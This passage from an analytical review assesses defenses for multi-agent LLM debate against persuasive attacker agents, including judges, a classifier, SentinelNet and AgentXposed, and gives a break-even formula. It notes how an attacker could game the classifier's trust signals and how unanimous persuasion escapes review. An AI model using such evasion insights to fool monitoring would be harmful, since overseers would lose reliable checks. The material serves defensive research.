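With the same two rates, the judge would break even if dissenters were right in about 32% of split debates, compared with 25.5% in this experiment. A successful attack creates more debates in which the dissenter is right. If dissenters were right in 60% of split debates, the judge would gain about 17 correct answers per 100 split debates. This assumes that the judge would recognize a correct dissenter as often as before, which may be too generous because an attacked transcript contains arguments written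 to discredit the dissenter.

### A classifier that counts instead of judging

He and colleagues proposed replacing the judge with a small statistical classifier. The classifier uses 22 measurements of each debate, such as how many endorsements each side received and whether the dissenter kept its position and introduced new arguments. Eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the quality of the reasoning and flags agents that switched without giving a reason of their own.

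The classifier overturned only 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.71 points. Without GPT-4o's eight measurements, the gain was still 1.43 points. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each test using the same results they reported. The best single cutoff for all six tests raised accuracy by 1.08 points.

An attacker could exploit some of these measurements. The classifier rates a dissenter as more trustworthy if it never wavers and keeps bringing new arguments, and a persuasive attacker that has not yet won anyone over behaves the same way. The classifier might then reverse a vote that the attacker had lost. The mistakes it made without an attacker suggest this risk. In six of its nine wrong reversals, the mistaken dissenter had behaved much like a correct one, for example by holding firm or sounding confident.

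Neither the judge nor the classifier intervened in unanimous debates. A system that reviews only split debates will never review one in which an attacker has persuaded every debater.

### Blocking agents during the debate

*SentinelNet*'s tests did include attackers, which made up three of the eight agents. Its defense is another filter, in which a small model trained on attacked debates with known answers scores each message. After every round, each protected agent permanently blocks the lowest-scoring senders. The setup includes a judge, but the reported accuracy comes from majority votes, and the paper doesn't test the judge as a defense.

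Under a persuasion attack, the defended group's accuracy rose from 70% in round 1 to 90% in round 3. Accuracy without an attack was 97 to 98%. Using 70% as the accuracy under attack gives a recovery fraction of 0.71 to 0.74, but this isn't a proper comparison because the 70% comes from round 1 of the defended debate rather than round 3 of an undefended one. If an undefended group would have fallen to 50% by round 3, the fraction would be about 0.84.

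The paper's headline figure, that the defense recovers 95% of system accuracy, seems to be a different measure. It is close to the defended accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. By that measure, a group with 70% accuracy and no defense would already have "recovered" about 72%.

The abstract also describes detection as close to 100% within two rounds, but the detailed results range from 85.9% to 92.1%, with 8 to 13% of benign agents wrongly flagged. The blocking rule removes a fixed number of senders each round, so it blocks benign agents even when no one is attacking. The paper doesn't report accuracy for a defended group without attackers, so readers can't tell how much this reduces accuracy.

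*Who's the Mole?* (2025) comes closer to interrogation. It introduced AgentXposed, whose questions did little better than random ones in the later Bot-Mod experiments. AgentXposed asks the members of a group indirect questions, following a police interviewing method called the Reid technique, and an AI judge scores changes in their consistency or strategy. When the system flags an agent, it either reminds the agent of its proper task over several messages or removes it from the group. Both responses help only if the group still has work to do.

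### Larger groups, second thoughts and early agreement

*When Allies Turn Foes* (Zhang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested three simpler remedies, none using a judge, against one or two attackers: adding benign agents, asking agents to double-check their own answers, and letting the benign agents reach agreement before the attacker joined. All three helped on average.

Their main score, the System Defense Index, can't be converted into a recovery fraction. For a group with one benign agent, it is

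SDI = [*F*/(*T* + 1)] × (share of rounds in which the agent did not give the attacker's answer).

Here *T* is the number of rounds and *F* is the round in which the agent first gave the attacker's answer, or *T* + 1 if it never did. In a three-round debate, an agent that first gives the attacker's answer in round 2 and keeps that answer scores 2/4 × 1/3, or 0.17. One that first gives it in round 3 scores 3/4 × 2/3, or 0.50. The later one scores higher even though both finish with the same wrong answer, and the delay is valuable only if something happens in the meantime.

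Zhang and colleagues also report how much accuracy fell between the first and third rounds. With one attacker, adding benign agents made a large difference:

| Model | Fall with one benign agent | Fall with five benign agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 points | 17 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 points | 8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 points | 6 points |
| QwQ-32B | 14 points | 5 points |

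With two attackers and five benign agents, accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points. These results are more encouraging than those of Amayuelas and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell by a similar proportion whatever the group's size. Both studies included GPT-3.5 agents, so a difference in models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The studies differed in their questions and in the order in which agents spoke.

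The double-checking prompt, which shows an agent its own answer with an instruction to check it step by step, resembles a question that a judge might ask. Zhang and colleagues saw some misled agents correct themselves and some correct agents hold their answers more firmly. But an agent that started out wrong could also hold its wrong answer more firmly. They used the prompt during the debate, so its effect after the last round is unknown.

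### How common attacks must be for a judge to pay

A judge that undoes attacks may still lower accuracy overall if attacks are rare. Let *p* be the share of debates under attack. Let *g* be the accuracy that the judge adds in those debates, and *h* the accuracy that it costs in all the others. On average, the judge changes accuracy by

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

This is positive only if

*p* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

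Suppose the judge raises accuracy by 20 percentage points in debates under attack (*g* = 0.20) and lowers it by 1 point in the rest (*h* = 0.01). It improves overall accuracy only if more than 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%, of debates are under attack. In 1,000 debates with 20 attacks, it would gain 4 correct answers and lose about 10. With 100 attacks, it would gain 20 and lose 9.

Nobody has measured both *g* and *h* for a post-debate judge. If *g* stays at 0.20 and *h* is the 1.37-point loss that He and colleagues found, the threshold rises to 6.4%. If an attacker also learns to persuade the judge, so that *g* drops to 0.05 while *h* keeps its original value, the threshold is 16.7%.

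In the debates of Ju and colleagues, the W-MSR filter raises overall accuracy if more than about 2.4% of debates are under attack, the SAC filter if more than 5% are, and the CP-WBFT filter if more than 13% are. These thresholds are rough, because the accuracy the filters lost in debates without an attack was about as small as the variation between repeated runs. Adversarial training raised accuracy in those debates too, so it has no threshold.

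The formula treats every wrong answer as equally bad, but an attacker is likely to choose questions on which a wrong answer does the most damage. If each answer the judge saves from an attack is worth *w* times as much as each answer it spoils, the threshold becomes *h*/(*wg* + *h*). With the illustrative values and *w* = 10, the judge does more good than harm once about one debate in 200 is under attack.

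A more cautious judge, such as one that must identify a faulty step before it overturns a vote, could also lower the threshold. It would undo fewer attacks, so this lowers the threshold only if *h* shrinks by a larger proportion than *g*. If the rule halved *g* to 0.10 but cut *h* to 0.002, the threshold would fall from 4.8% to 2.0%. With these numbers, the less cautious judge would still save more answers when more than about 7% of debates are under attack.
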